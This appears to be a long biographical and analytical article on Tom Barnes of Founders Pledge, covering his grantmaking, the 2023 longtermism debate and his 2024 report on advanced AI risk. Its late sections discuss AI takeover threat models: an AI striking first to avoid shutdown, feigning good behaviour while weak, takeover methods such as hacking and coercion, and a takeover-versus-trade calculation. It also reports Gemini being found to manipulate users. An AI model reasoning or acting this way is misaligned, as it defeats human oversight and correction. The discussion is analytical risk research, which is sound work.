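# Tom Barnes: career and AI risk research at Founders Pledge

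## Education, posts and colleagues

Tom Barnes is a researcher who advises philanthropists on which work on catastrophic risks to fund, and the author of a long 2024 report on the risks of advanced AI. He joined Founders Pledge, a London-based non-profit that helps entrepreneurs give money away, in September 2021. He spent part of 2024 on secondment (a temporary posting) to the UK government as an AI policy expert.

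"Advanced AI" is a deliberately loose term. When a reader asked how it differed from similar terms, Barnes replied in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that he meant much the same as "transformative AI", which is roughly AI able to transform society.

### Founders Pledge and effective altruism

Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. Its members promise part of their proceeds to charity and get free research and advice on where to give. By April 2025 it had more than 2,050 members in over 45 countries, who had pledged more than $11.5 billion and donated over $1.5 billion. The research matters in large part because members have not yet donated most of the money they pledged.

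Barnes came to this work through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Zhang, Parikh and Barnes (2023), in *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, described its core as an impartial and "scope-sensitive" concern for welfare, meaning that a stranger's life counts as much as a neighbour's and that helping a thousand people matters far more than helping ten. Taking both principles seriously leads to cause impartiality, which is choosing which problem to work on by how much good can be done, without prior attachment to one cause, so that malaria, factory farming and pandemics all compete for the same money.

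Some people in the movement go on to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, usually because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Longtermists tend to worry most about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers any risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or advanced AI. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. It would also be terrible for people alive today, so people can want to prevent it without being longtermists. In November 2023, Barnes discussed in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* whether charities should therefore talk about catastrophes and drop the longtermism.

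### From Warwick to Founders Pledge

Barnes studied Philosophy, Politics and Economics at the University of Warwick and got involved with the effective altruism group there. After graduating in July 2021, he interned at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies which problems and projects deserve priority. Founders Pledge counts it among its research partners. Barnes started at Founders Pledge that September. These dates come from the older of two staff biographies that Founders Pledge has published.

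By the time of a 2023 fundraising campaign, Barnes was an Applied Researcher at Founders Pledge. Applied researchers there study a problem closely enough to tell members which organisations could use their money well. They usually produce a written report and a list of charities they have evaluated. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* followed this format in June 2024, presenting a 140-page technical report, a condensed version and four organisations to fund.

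Barnes also researched subjects other than AI. According to the short biography in Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*, he had investigated causes and charities in global health and development as well as in global catastrophic risks. These areas require rather different kinds of research, because a charity that hands out medicine can often show measured results within a few years. Researchers have to rely much more on judgement when they assess a group that tries to make nuclear war less likely, since it can't show such results.

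The two versions of the staff biography agree on the outline of the career and differ in the details.

| | Older version | Newer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title on joining in September 2021 | Junior Researcher | Researcher |
| Subject of the internship | "various longtermist causes" | "various future issues" |
| Effective altruism group at Warwick | Included | Left out |
| Month of graduation | July 2021 | Left out |
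| Secondment to the UK government | Absent | Included, dated 2024 |

The newer wording was on the staff page in June 2026 and also appears under the announcement of the AI report. Founders Pledge gave no reason for the edits. The two versions conflict only on Barnes's starting title. The older one is probably better evidence for it, because Founders Pledge wrote it closer to when he started.

Barnes worked in philanthropy before he became a government adviser. When Founders Pledge announced the AI report in June 2024, it dated his secondment to "earlier this year", so the posting fell in the first half of 2024, more than two years after he joined the organisation.

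### Two funds

Alongside his main job, Barnes worked part-time for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, one of four funds run by EA Funds, which pools donations from individuals and distributes them as grants. The other three pay for direct work on animal welfare, global health and the long-term future. EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* describes the fund as supporting such work indirectly, through projects that bring it more people, money or knowledge, such as student groups, podcasts, fundraising organisations and research on how to choose between causes.

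Barnes was at the fund by January 2023, the date of the earliest grant that lists him as investigator. He began as an assistant fund manager. According to *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023), the fund's report on its grants up to that month, he made the first investigation of an application and wrote it up for the permanent managers, who then voted without him. The report describes five of these grants, which totalled $149,800 of the roughly $2.1 million the fund had granted so far that year. One paid for a conference in Birmingham for school pupils and gave its organisers about twice what they had requested. Another funded a biosecurity researcher for six months to look for a more useful career. The researcher tried out for several jobs, decided to go back and finish a PhD, and planned to return $5,500 of the $15,500 grant.

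The clearest example of Barnes's reasoning is a $21,800 grant to The Life You Can Save, a charity that raises money for other charities, to print and give away about 4,000 copies of the book of the same name in Australia.

- The charity had reported moving about $23 million to its recommended charities in 2021 on a budget of $1.3 million, a ratio that the fund put at 18.5 to 1.
- Some donors would have given anyway. Allowing for them brought the ratio down to about 16, so that $21,800 might raise some $350,000.
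- The recommended charities seemed three to four times less cost-effective than those of GiveWell, an evaluator with a stricter standard. Dividing 16 by 4 leaves 4, which means that a dollar of grant looked about as good as four dollars given straight to GiveWell's choices.

The weak step in the estimate is the small reduction from 18.5 to 16, which assumes that most donors gave because of the charity. On reflection, some of the fund's staff decided they had been too optimistic about this, but they still thought the grant was worth making. The estimate also assumes that a dollar spent on printing books is as effective as the charity's average dollar, which may not be true.

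In answers to donors' questions on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Barnes gave a cruder example of such a calculation, in which a $1,000 grant leads one new donor to give $5,000 over ten years. He warned that multipliers of this kind often need a heavy discount. He also said that, to avoid being swayed by the price, he would read a project's plans and write down what he would be willing to pay before looking at how much the applicant was asking for.

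In summer 2023 the fund had five part-time managers. It then loosened its ties with Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that had supplied over 80% of its money in 2022, and the number of managers fell to three. By late 2023 only Barnes and Caleb Parikh, the acting chair, remained. Barnes, who had by then moved from assistant to fund manager, gave this account in early 2024 as part of a public apology. An applicant had needed an answer by 24 November, but Barnes, who was leading on the case, did not reach a final recommendation until 30 November. He doubted that the fund's total staffing had been more than about a quarter of one full-time post.

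The fund's statistics fit his account that most applicants heard back in reasonable time and a few waited far too long. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *March 2024*, reported a median response time of 27 days and an average of 42 days for the preceding nine and a half months. A minority of very slow decisions would produce a gap of that size.

New managers joined the fund after February 2024, including Harri Besceli, whose *Brief updates on EAIF* still listed Barnes as a fund manager working about five hours a week. Barnes had left by 24 November 2025, when *Marginal Funding at EAIF* (Besceli 2025) named only Besceli and Jamie Harris as current managers. The fund has since moved away from the part-time model. EA Funds became part of the Centre for Effective Altruism in mid-2025, and in spring 2026 the new director of EA Funds advertised for a full-time head of the Infrastructure Fund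 in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, and acknowledged that some applicants had waited too long.

Barnes also had a smaller side role in 2023, when he represented the Patient Philanthropy Fund, one of Founders Pledge's own funds, in the EA Forum's donation election. Forum users voted on how to share out a pot of money. Giving What We Can, which hosted the fundraising page, named him as the person raising money for the fund, which is a different role from managing it.

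Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money now to spend it later, when it may do more good. The fund's goal is to find the best moment to give as well as the best recipient, and that moment might be decades or even centuries away. One argument for waiting is compound growth. At a real return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $11,500 in fifty years. Another is that a reserve would be available in an unforeseen emergency. But invested money does nothing about dangers that arrive before it is spent, so donors who expect powerful AI within a few years have a reason to spend sooner. Founders Pledge runs the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund for them. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describes that fund as the one that pays out now and the patient fund as the long-term reserve.

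### Colleagues and co-authors

Matt Lerner became head of research at Founders Pledge in July 2021, two months before Barnes started. Lerner is a quantitative social scientist who had worked as a data scientist and journalist at the World Bank and the *Economist*. Christian Ruhl joined in November 2021 from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for global affairs. He had written a dissertation at Cambridge on Cold War nuclear strategy, and Founders Pledge lists him as Global Catastrophic Risks Lead. Both were Barnes's colleagues while he wrote the AI report.

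The others joined after its publication. According to Founders Pledge's biography of Eli Sepulveda, Sepulveda started in October 2024 as a research assistant for the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, while still a student. Sammy Martin joined in 2025 after working on forecasting catastrophic AI risks at the Transformative Futures Institute. Founders Pledge says Martin looks for funding opportunities in AI safety and international security, which is close to what Barnes had been doing for AI. Neither biography describes Martin as a replacement.

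Libbie Prescott was the most senior of the newcomers. Founders Pledge introduced her as its new lead for global catastrophic risks in *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*, an undated announcement that was online by February 2026. She has a doctorate in molecular biology from Oxford and had been a US diplomat and a programme director at the US National Academies.

None of these people is listed as a co-author with Barnes. Founders Pledge calls him "the report's author" in its announcement of the AI report and credits nobody else with writing it. Lerner and Ruhl may well have read drafts, as colleagues in a small team do, but that is a guess.

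Barnes's documented collaborators come from the Infrastructure Fund. Barnes and Linch Zhang were the main writers of its June 2023 report, working from an early draft by Max Daniel, with help from Michelle Hutchinson, Peter Wildeford and Parikh. Zhang led the March 2024 report, co-written with Parikh, Besceli and Barnes. Zhang had been a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities before moving to EA Funds full-time, but there is no evidence that the two worked together during Barnes's internship. Barnes's name is also on the December 2023 plan, with Zhang's and Parikh's, but the plan is poor evidence of his own thinking. According to the post, it began as an internal memo by Parikh, which Zhang adapted, and "I" in the text normally means Parikh.

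### Present position

Whether Barnes still works at Founders Pledge is unclear. His staff page was online in June 2026, but in September 2026 Founders Pledge listed only three people on its catastrophic-risks team, with Lerner as programme lead and Martin and Sepulveda under him.

Neither fact is strong evidence of whether Barnes has left. The site's staff pages do not always match the team list. Ruhl's page was still up in November 2026 and gave his title as lead, although the September list gives Lerner that position and omits Ruhl. The list also omits Prescott, less than a year after he was welcomed as head of the programme. The list itself may be out of date, since it gives Martin's title as Applied Researcher, while his staff page gives it as Senior Researcher. Barnes had also worked on global health, so he could have moved to another part of the research team.

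General web searches for his name find no later post, but the name is common and an unannounced job change would be easy to miss. One of his last dated public appearances is an interview about the AI report, the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, released on 12 September 2024. The last dated Founders Pledge statement that clearly shows him working there is the June 2024 announcement.

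## The 2023 argument over longtermism and catastrophic risk

Barnes's fullest public statement on why people should work on catastrophic risks is a forum post of 27 November 2023, "Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift". He labelled it "pretty uncertain, somewhat rambly" and said the next day that he had written it somewhat off the cuff. He thought that effective altruism organisations were moving away from using the long-run future to justify work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and were talking about global catastrophic risks directly. He guessed that this would bring in more people and money, which he counted as a benefit. But he worried that it would also draw attention away from other ways of improving the long-run future, and that people would lose track of why they were working on these risks.

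Barnes's evidence was mostly a series of new names for teams and funds over about six months. Open Philanthropy had renamed its "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "GCR Capacity Building". Giving What We Can had called a new fund "Risk and Resilience", and the Longtermism Fund, which it ran with the philanthropic adviser Longview, had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Barnes also cited private conversations and a post by Claire Zabel, who led the renamed team at Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge made similar changes to Barnes's staff biography. New names don't show that any money moved, and a commenter called Arepo doubted that much had changed, since EA Funds still had its long-term future fund and had discontinued its global health fund.

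### Was it public relations?

Barnes guessed that the change was "almost entirely" due to concern about longtermism's public image. Two people close to the decisions disagreed. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, said the organization had wanted a category for donors with different values, including those who want to protect future generations and those who think a catastrophe in the next few decades is likely enough to threaten people alive now. It had stopped handling communications for the Longtermism Fund so that it could evaluate Longview's grants more independently. Townsend, who finds longtermism very compelling, had also noticed a move away from it, which disappointed him.

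Zabel replied that public relations was not the main motive for her argument, and said she had drafted it in summer 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November and badly damaged effective altruism's reputation. The date is good evidence that she was not responding to that damage, but weaker evidence that she was not concerned with broader appeal, because Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, argued largely that the movement was missing out on capable people who found its ideas too utilitarian or too philosophical. She also thought that powerful AI might arrive soon, in which case people could see the danger without a theory about distant generations. At least one supporter of the simpler pitch made the marketing case openly, calling longtermism "bad marketing and unnecessarily exclusionary" in a comment on *We should say more than x-risk is high*.

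David Moss, who studied public attitudes at Rethink Priorities, questioned whether the new language was better public relations. He knew of no study that had tested it directly, and said the results of such tests often surprised the organisations that commissioned them.

Rethink Priorities later ran three pilot surveys. In the British one, about 1,200 adults rated ideas on a seven-point scale. Global catastrophic risk reduction averaged 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. Longtermism also did worst in an American survey of about 2,100 adults, whether people saw the word, a description of the idea or both. This supports the view that the new label is more popular, but the descriptions differed in more than their philosophy. The description of catastrophic risk reduction listed concrete dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, while the one for longtermism mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands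 of years away". The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions before they had tested more wordings. Moss was right about surprises, as prediction markets on six of the results got four wrong.

People can also like a phrase without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued that warnings of extinction had failed to produce sustained public action on AI, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. If they are right, a group that cared only about popularity might stop talking about catastrophe too.

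### Extinction and disasters that humanity survives

Barnes's first argument against the new language comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose one disaster kills 99% of people and the survivors rebuild, while another kills everyone. For someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, the second is far worse, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. The term "global catastrophic risk" covers both disasters and so obscures this difference.

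Arepo replied that the argument depended heavily on the words "if humanity recovers". Survivors might rebuild farms and cities but never settle other planets, which Arepo thought mattered most on a longtermist view. Another commenter, titotal, added that disasters short of extinction may be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction. It is much easier to imagine a virus that kills half the world than one that reaches every bunker and remote village.

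The disagreement is about how likely a disaster short of extinction is to permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance this century of a disaster that kills 99% of people, and a 0.1% chance of extinction. If one in fifty of the lesser disasters caused permanent ruin, they would add 5% × 2% = 0.1% to the risk of such ruin, as much as extinction does. If the share were higher, a longtermist should worry more about the lesser disasters than about extinction.

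Nobody in the thread had good evidence for that fraction. A commenter called Pablo argued that a few thousand survivors would stay vulnerable for a long time and that the risks would add up until they recovered. Titotal thought a plague might remove other dangers, since the survivors would be less able to maintain nuclear weapons or build advanced AI. Studies of how past societies recovered from collapse would help, although none of those collapses was global. Stephen Clare suggested avoiding the problem by talking about "caring for future generations", which keeps Parfit's distinction without using the word longtermism.

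### From an okay future to a great one

Avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee a good future. Barnes supposed that preventing extinction might move humanity from 0% to 1% of its potential, a gain of one point. Going from that "okay" future to a "great" one at 100% would gain 99 points, so he concluded that the second step was 99 times as valuable.

This is a comparison of prizes, and it leaves out the chance of winning them. To compare two projects, a donor has to multiply each gain by how much the project raises the chance of achieving it. Here are some made-up chances for projects that cost the same:

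| Project | Gain if achieved | Added chance of achieving it | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent extinction | 1 point | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 points |
| Improve the future, optimistic case | 99 points | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 points |
| Improve the future, break-even case | 99 points | 1 in 99,000 | 0.001 points |
| Improve the future, pessimistic case | 99 points | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 points |

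So improving the future is the better choice only if preventing extinction is less than 99 times easier. Survival may also be worth more than one point. If survivors had a 10% chance of reaching the great future without further help, and otherwise got the okay one, survival would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 points.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) developed a similar argument with a model in which the expected value of the future is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by how good the future will be if we survive. If the chance of survival is 80% and the future would achieve 10% of what is possible, raising survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points of value, while raising quality by one percentage point adds 0.8, eight times as much. The gap is wider when the same share of each problem is removed. Removing 1% of the risk adds 0.02 points,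 while removing 1% of the shortfall in quality adds 0.72, 36 times as much. William MacAskill conceded in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. With quality at 10%, that means a risk above 90%.

According to Forethought, the case was most likely to fail because people might not be able to do much to improve the far future. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules on the rights of AI systems or the use of space may need international agreement. Participants kept raising the same doubt when the EA Forum debated the question in March 2025, according to *Existential Choices Debate Week*. The most useful evidence would be examples of people deliberately changing institutions or values in ways that lasted.

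The 99-to-1 example is a weak argument for preferring the word longtermism because it counts equally against longtermists who focus on extinction, as Vasco Grilo pointed out in a January 2026 reply. He made the same point about Barnes's warning that preventing catastrophes could do harm if the future contains more suffering than happiness, for instance because factory farming never ends.

Barnes made a stronger argument when he said that a focus on catastrophes leaves out other longtermist work, such as reforming institutions, research on global priorities and patient philanthropy. Townsend answered that Giving What We Can would still recommend projects that make sense only to longtermists. Arepo agreed that people had neglected such work but blamed longtermists, who had concentrated on extinction because other changes were hard to think about. MacAskill later argued in *Effective altruism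 in the age of AGI* that the movement should spread its people and money across a wider range of problems, including preserving democracy and space governance.

### The case without longtermism

Barnes guessed that someone who cares only about those alive today would do more good by helping people and animals directly. He thought that reducing the suffering of farmed animals probably improved welfare more than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, which looked very hard. He said he hadn't "done the numbers", but wondered why, if he was wrong, people in effective altruism still gave to global health. Barnes did take AI seriously as a subject. Six weeks earlier he had posted ten research ideas on how to divide resources within AI risk, and his 2024 report would recommend AI organisations to donors.

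A commenter named Vanessa, who works on technical AI safety and is not a longtermist, said that people like her were already in the field and that more would join. Barnes asked whether an impartial person with almost no belief in longtermism would do more good by donating to reducing AI and other catastrophic risks than to animal welfare or global health. He called this the crux, and asked about donations because they don't depend on a person's skills. Vanessa said yes. She added that the argument applies even to people who are partial to their own family or country, since a disaster that killed most people would kill most of them too.

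Ian David Moss had made rough estimates of this kind at the Effective Institutions Project. He found catastrophe prevention hard to beat even when he counted only the next ten years, provided the donor could accept very uncertain estimates. He thought people had misread the advice of charity evaluators, who had found the best cause only among those with strong evidence. But he left animals out of his estimates, so they did not test the comparison Barnes thought was strongest.

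Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, in expectation. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, saving that many would cost $4 billion. Counting only people alive today, reducing extinction risk therefore saves more lives per dollar if $4 billion lowers the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. The hard part is estimating how much that money would lower the risk.

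Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk was justified in most of the scenarios he modelled, even when he placed no value on future generations. This supports Vanessa's case for government spending but doesn't settle Barnes's question about donations. Jones valued a life at about $10 million, so a donor who can save one for $5,000 would be applying a standard 2,000 times stricter.

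Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought such calculations left out the most important consideration. He argued that if advanced AI could make the lives of people already alive more than a thousand times better, helping them survive to see it would outweigh nearly everything else. Someone who finds that prospect too speculative has much less reason to agree.

### Candour

Barnes also objected on grounds of integrity. He thought it was probably wrong to persuade people to support a cause for one reason while secretly wanting them to support it for another. Doing so could also cause practical problems. If only longtermism justifies work on catastrophes, and longtermism turns out to be false, impartial people should move to something else, but recruits who never learned cause impartiality would stay where they were. Ollie Base had raised a similar worry in reply to Zabel, asking whether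 the movement would have taken much longer to notice existential risk if it had settled on "effective charities are very effective" as its pitch in the early 2010s.

Arepo thought the movement had been less honest before the shift. Scott Alexander's *Long-termism vs. Existential Risk* and Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* had favoured telling people that these risks might kill them and everyone they know. Arepo found this very misleading from anyone who would ignore a disaster that left even a tiny fraction of humanity alive.

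The charge of deception doesn't fit Nanda well. He wrote that he gives more weight to people alive now and does not really identify as a longtermist, so the pitch was close to his own reasons. Zabel cited honesty as a reason for the change, because she felt uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on existential risk. Whether a pitch is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes, so a survey of people in the field about their actual motives would show how common the problem is. Organisations can avoid deception by stating both reasons, as Giving What We Can did.

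### The Infrastructure Fund

Barnes's concern for cause impartiality also explains his support for the Infrastructure Fund's new direction. In December 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed focusing the fund on "principles-first" work, which supports people who want to do good impartially without assuming that, say, AI will arrive soon or shrimp can suffer. Under the plan, the fund could pay for a student magazine that covered both biosecurity and factory farming, but would not support a biology student who wanted to learn how intelligence agencies monitor biological threats.

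Nine days after his post, Barnes wrote that he was "pretty excited" by the plan and that the community was "fundamentally worth fighting for". He shared the doubts about whether the project was viable, how the fund would judge grants and whether the idea was philosophically coherent. He later described the focus as the fund's comparative advantage and did not claim that the whole movement should adopt it. He guessed that principles-first work would still receive a shrinking share of the movement's money, because Open Philanthropy was much larger and funded work on particular causes. Harri Besceli later reported that the fund was happy with the new focus.

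The following month, Barnes, Zhang and Parikh (2024) took questions from the public in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*. Barnes said he would like to fund more research on which causes deserve priority, but thought it would be very difficult to revive the flow of new ideas that effective altruism had in the 2000s and early 2010s. Such research can lead in unpopular directions, and it may take years to learn whether it helped. He also worried that fundraising groups were distancing themselves from the movement, which could leave community projects without money.

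One donor asked what share of past grants had done at least as much good per dollar as a typical grant to one of GiveWell's top charities. Barnes could not say, because the fund had no systematic way of classifying old grants as successes or failures. He personally thought the mean grant was "likely more impactful" than a typical GiveWell grant. He expected many grants to move more money to GiveWell's charities than they cost, and others supported animal welfare or the long-term future, where he saw even greater opportunities.

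The claim is about the mean, which a few big successes can raise a lot. If nine grants in ten did half as much good as GiveWell's and the tenth did twenty times as much, the mean would be 2.45 times GiveWell's even though most grants had done worse. Barnes said the two organisations were hard to compare, since GiveWell looks for health projects with a high chance of saving lives within a few years, while the fund makes riskier bets on weaker evidence. He called any answer "pretty subjective and prone to error". The fund asked grantees to report their results after six months and checked their past plans when they applied for renewal, but Barnes considered the lack of proper evaluation a problem and wanted to fix it.

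## The government secondment and the 2024 report on advanced AI

### Ten ideas on dividing resources

In October 2023, a few months before he went to work for the UK government, Barnes posted ten research ideas on how to divide money and people within work on AI existential risk. He said he would be excited if someone tried them, but didn't claim they were more valuable than other work. Six concern which dangers and countries matter most, when powerful AI will arrive, how AI companies decide what to release, and how to reason about priorities or model them. The other four directly address what donors should do with their money.

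Barnes wanted someone to find out how resources are split between risks, types of work and countries. Donors need to know this because the best projects in a crowded field usually have funding already, so an extra dollar does less there. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has said that it and its partner Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of charitable money for AI safety. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. A mistake about priorities by a funder that large can leave a whole kind of work short of money.

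He also asked how to divide money between "AI safety" (here, technical research on making AI systems reliable and controllable) and "AI governance" (the laws, institutions and agreements around them). In principle, a donor should give to whichever would do more good with the next dollar. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Michael Dickens later chose to focus on policy advocacy over technical research, mainly because it was much more neglected. Neglectedness is a reasonable starting point, but a neglected field can still be a poor use of money if extra advocacy rarely changes a law. Coefficient Giving's regret about technical research suggests favoring that side instead, although both could be short of money.

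Another idea was about when to spend money. Suppose invested money grows by 5% a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that powerful AI arrives and makes it too late to spend the money usefully. After ten years, $1,000 would have grown to $1,629 but would have only a 35% chance of still being useful, so its expected value would be about $568. If the yearly chance were 2%, the expected value would be about $1,331. If the opportunities are equally good now and later, waiting is better only when the yearly chance is below about 4.8%.

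Barnes also listed the correlation between safety and capabilities. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product, which might bring dangerous systems sooner. A donor who pays for such research should count that risk against it, and may prefer work with less commercial value, such as tests for dangerous behaviour.

### The secondment

Barnes was seconded to the UK government in the first half of 2024. Founders Pledge described him as an "expert secondee at the heart of the UK government on AI policy", but did not specify his department, his duties or the exact dates.

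According to Founders Pledge, Barnes's main lesson from the secondment was that governments were not prepared for the dangers that advanced AI would very soon pose. His first-hand evidence covers only one government, but applying the conclusion to others is reasonable if the UK was ahead of most of them, as Founders Pledge evidently believes. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) credits the UK with some of the world's strongest AI safety infrastructure, including an AI Security Institute that tests models before release. If Barnes thought the UK was unprepared, less active governments were probably worse prepared. But without examples of what he saw, it is hard to tell whether the main problem was staff, legal powers, technical knowledge or political attention, which each need a different remedy.

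### The dangers in the report

Founders Pledge published Barnes's report in June 2024 as a guide for philanthropists. It begins with his view that general, highly capable AI systems were likely within the next couple of decades and possible within the next few years. Donors don't need a more precise date to act. Even a 20% chance of a dangerous technology arriving in five years would be a good reason to prepare now, since it takes years to train researchers and build institutions.

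On this argument, advanced AI systems would "radically upend the existing order" and create risks up to and including catastrophe. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* describes several of these risks. People could misuse AI for a biological attack or for military advantage. AI could also concentrate wealth and power among very few people, or make it harder to know what is true. Sufficiently advanced systems might also disempower or destroy humanity by accident, because they operate without regard for human priorities.

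Most of the criticism concerned the last of these dangers. On the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett raised three objections, two of them about AI that acts against people. Barnes answered another reader's question about terminology in the thread but did not respond to Barnett.

Barnett disputed a passage in the full report about alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. According to the passage, developers must both specify a good objective and get the AI to adopt it "on the first try". The passage's reasoning is that humans would shut down a misbehaving AI, so the AI would try to shut down humans first.

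Barnett replied that the first general AI systems would probably be too weak to overpower humanity. He expected capabilities to grow fairly gradually, giving developers many attempts and more evidence over time. He thought "last try" would be a better name than "first try" for the last system built before humans lose control. If "first try" means only that nobody can reverse the widespread use of AI, the same is true of electricity and the internet.

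Barnett is right about weak systems, because an AI that expects to be shut down has a reason to attack first only if it has a decent chance of winning. But a weak AI that wanted to survive could also behave well and wait. Early attempts would then look like successes and teach developers very little. So the disagreement is about whether tests on weaker systems show how stronger ones will behave.

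Some later experience fits Barnett's picture. FAR.AI, a research group that Barnes's report recommended, found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. According to Founders Pledge's 2026 account, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is little evidence about an AI that hides its aims, though, because anyone who ran the test could see Gemini's behaviour.

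The "first try" passage also fits poorly with the report's advice. The condensed version recommends contingency plans, like those for a pandemic, for AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk, and better ways to shut them down. These measures are useful only if people can survive a failure and respond to it, so the case for them is stronger if Barnett is right that there will be several tries.

### Would AI break the law?

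Another passage in the full report describes how a power-seeking AI might take over. It could hack computers, manipulate or coerce people, gain broad social influence, acquire money, or develop advanced technologies such as nanotechnology. Barnett thought this gave the impression that any AI with non-human goals would harm others to achieve them. He pointed out that people want food, houses and money, and usually get them through work and trade. He saw the legal system as a way for people with different goals to compromise, and expected it to become better at policing intelligent agents as AI systems took on roles within it.

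The passage is more cautious than this criticism suggests. It opens by saying that permanent takeover is "not obvious" even if people deploy power-seeking systems, and that people might be able to stop them. It lists possible methods of takeover without claiming that every such AI would use them. But Barnett did find a missing step, since listing ways an AI could take over doesn't explain why it would choose to do so rather than trade.

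One possible explanation is a large difference in power. Suppose an AI could get 30% of the resources it wants through lawful trade, while an attempted takeover would get it either everything or nothing. If it cares only about the expected amount, it should attempt the takeover once the chance of success is above 30%. Human criminals rarely have such good odds against a state, which is part of why laws restrain people who don't share the values behind them. Barnett's argument therefore depends on institutions keeping those odds low as AI improves. He also doubted that very intelligent AI would want resources or self-preservation unless developers trained it to have open-ended goals.

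An AI that never broke the law could still become rich and influential enough to leave people with little control, because some of the methods on the list, such as persuading voters and making money, are legal in many forms.

### Why companies might race

In the report's third step, Barnes argued that AI companies keep the profits from powerful systems while society bears much of the cost, as happens when a chemical company pollutes a river. Economists call such costs negative externalities. He added that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to cut corners on safety.

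Barnett thought this misidentified the problem. Developers would die in an extinction too, so it was unclear why they would race if they were rational and fully informed. He thought the main danger was ignorance, because nobody can easily predict the results of using AI widely over many years. Governments might tax or regulate AI development if the problem is externalities, but reducing ignorance requires more research into what AI will do.

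Sharing in the danger doesn't necessarily stop a race, however. Take two companies, with invented numbers. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 6% if only one does, and 2% if neither does. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points, getting ahead of its rival as a gain of 5, and falling behind as a loss of 5. Company A's expected results are then:

| | Company B races | Company B slows down |
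| --- | --- | --- |
| Company A races | −10 | −1 |
| Company A slows down | −11 | −2 |

Company A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and end up at −10, when they could have had −2 by slowing down together. They do this even though they know all the risks and would suffer from the catastrophe themselves. If getting ahead were worth less than 4 points, each would prefer to slow down. Whether they race therefore depends largely on how valuable the lead is compared with how much safer one company's restraint would make the world.

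There is some evidence that people in the industry see themselves in this position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This supports Barnes's account of racing over the idea that companies would hold back if only they understood the danger, though it is not proof, since a company has an obvious interest in blaming its pace on its rivals.

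Both problems can exist at once. A company that doesn't know how dangerous its next system is, and fears losing to a rival, is likely to accept the optimistic estimate. Barnes recommends coordination to address the racing and technical research to address the ignorance.

### From weak governments to donors

Barnes described governments as under-resourced, ill-equipped and vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that apply to them. He concluded that philanthropists "can and must step in" where governments and the private sector fall short.

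A gap in public protection doesn't by itself show that donors can fill it. The case for donor funding is strongest for things that are useful to everyone but that no company can sell. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* makes this argument for safety research, which it calls a global public good that attracts much less investment than work on capabilities. The case is weaker for advising governments. A state that depends on charities for its expertise may end up with rules that reflect the donors' opinions, which is a milder version of the capture that Barnes warned about. Founders Pledge could reduce that risk by funding groups with different views and publishing what its money pays for.

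The report recommends four priorities, and Founders Pledge matched each to an organisation.

| Priority | Organisation | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global resilience | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advises senior UK officials on extreme risks |
| Government capacity | Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) | Studies AI law, advises policymakers and trains lawyers |
| Coordination between major players | Effective Institutions Project | Connects AI companies, researchers, governments and funders |
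| Technical safety | FAR AI, now FAR.AI | Studies how to make AI robust, aligned and easier to evaluate |

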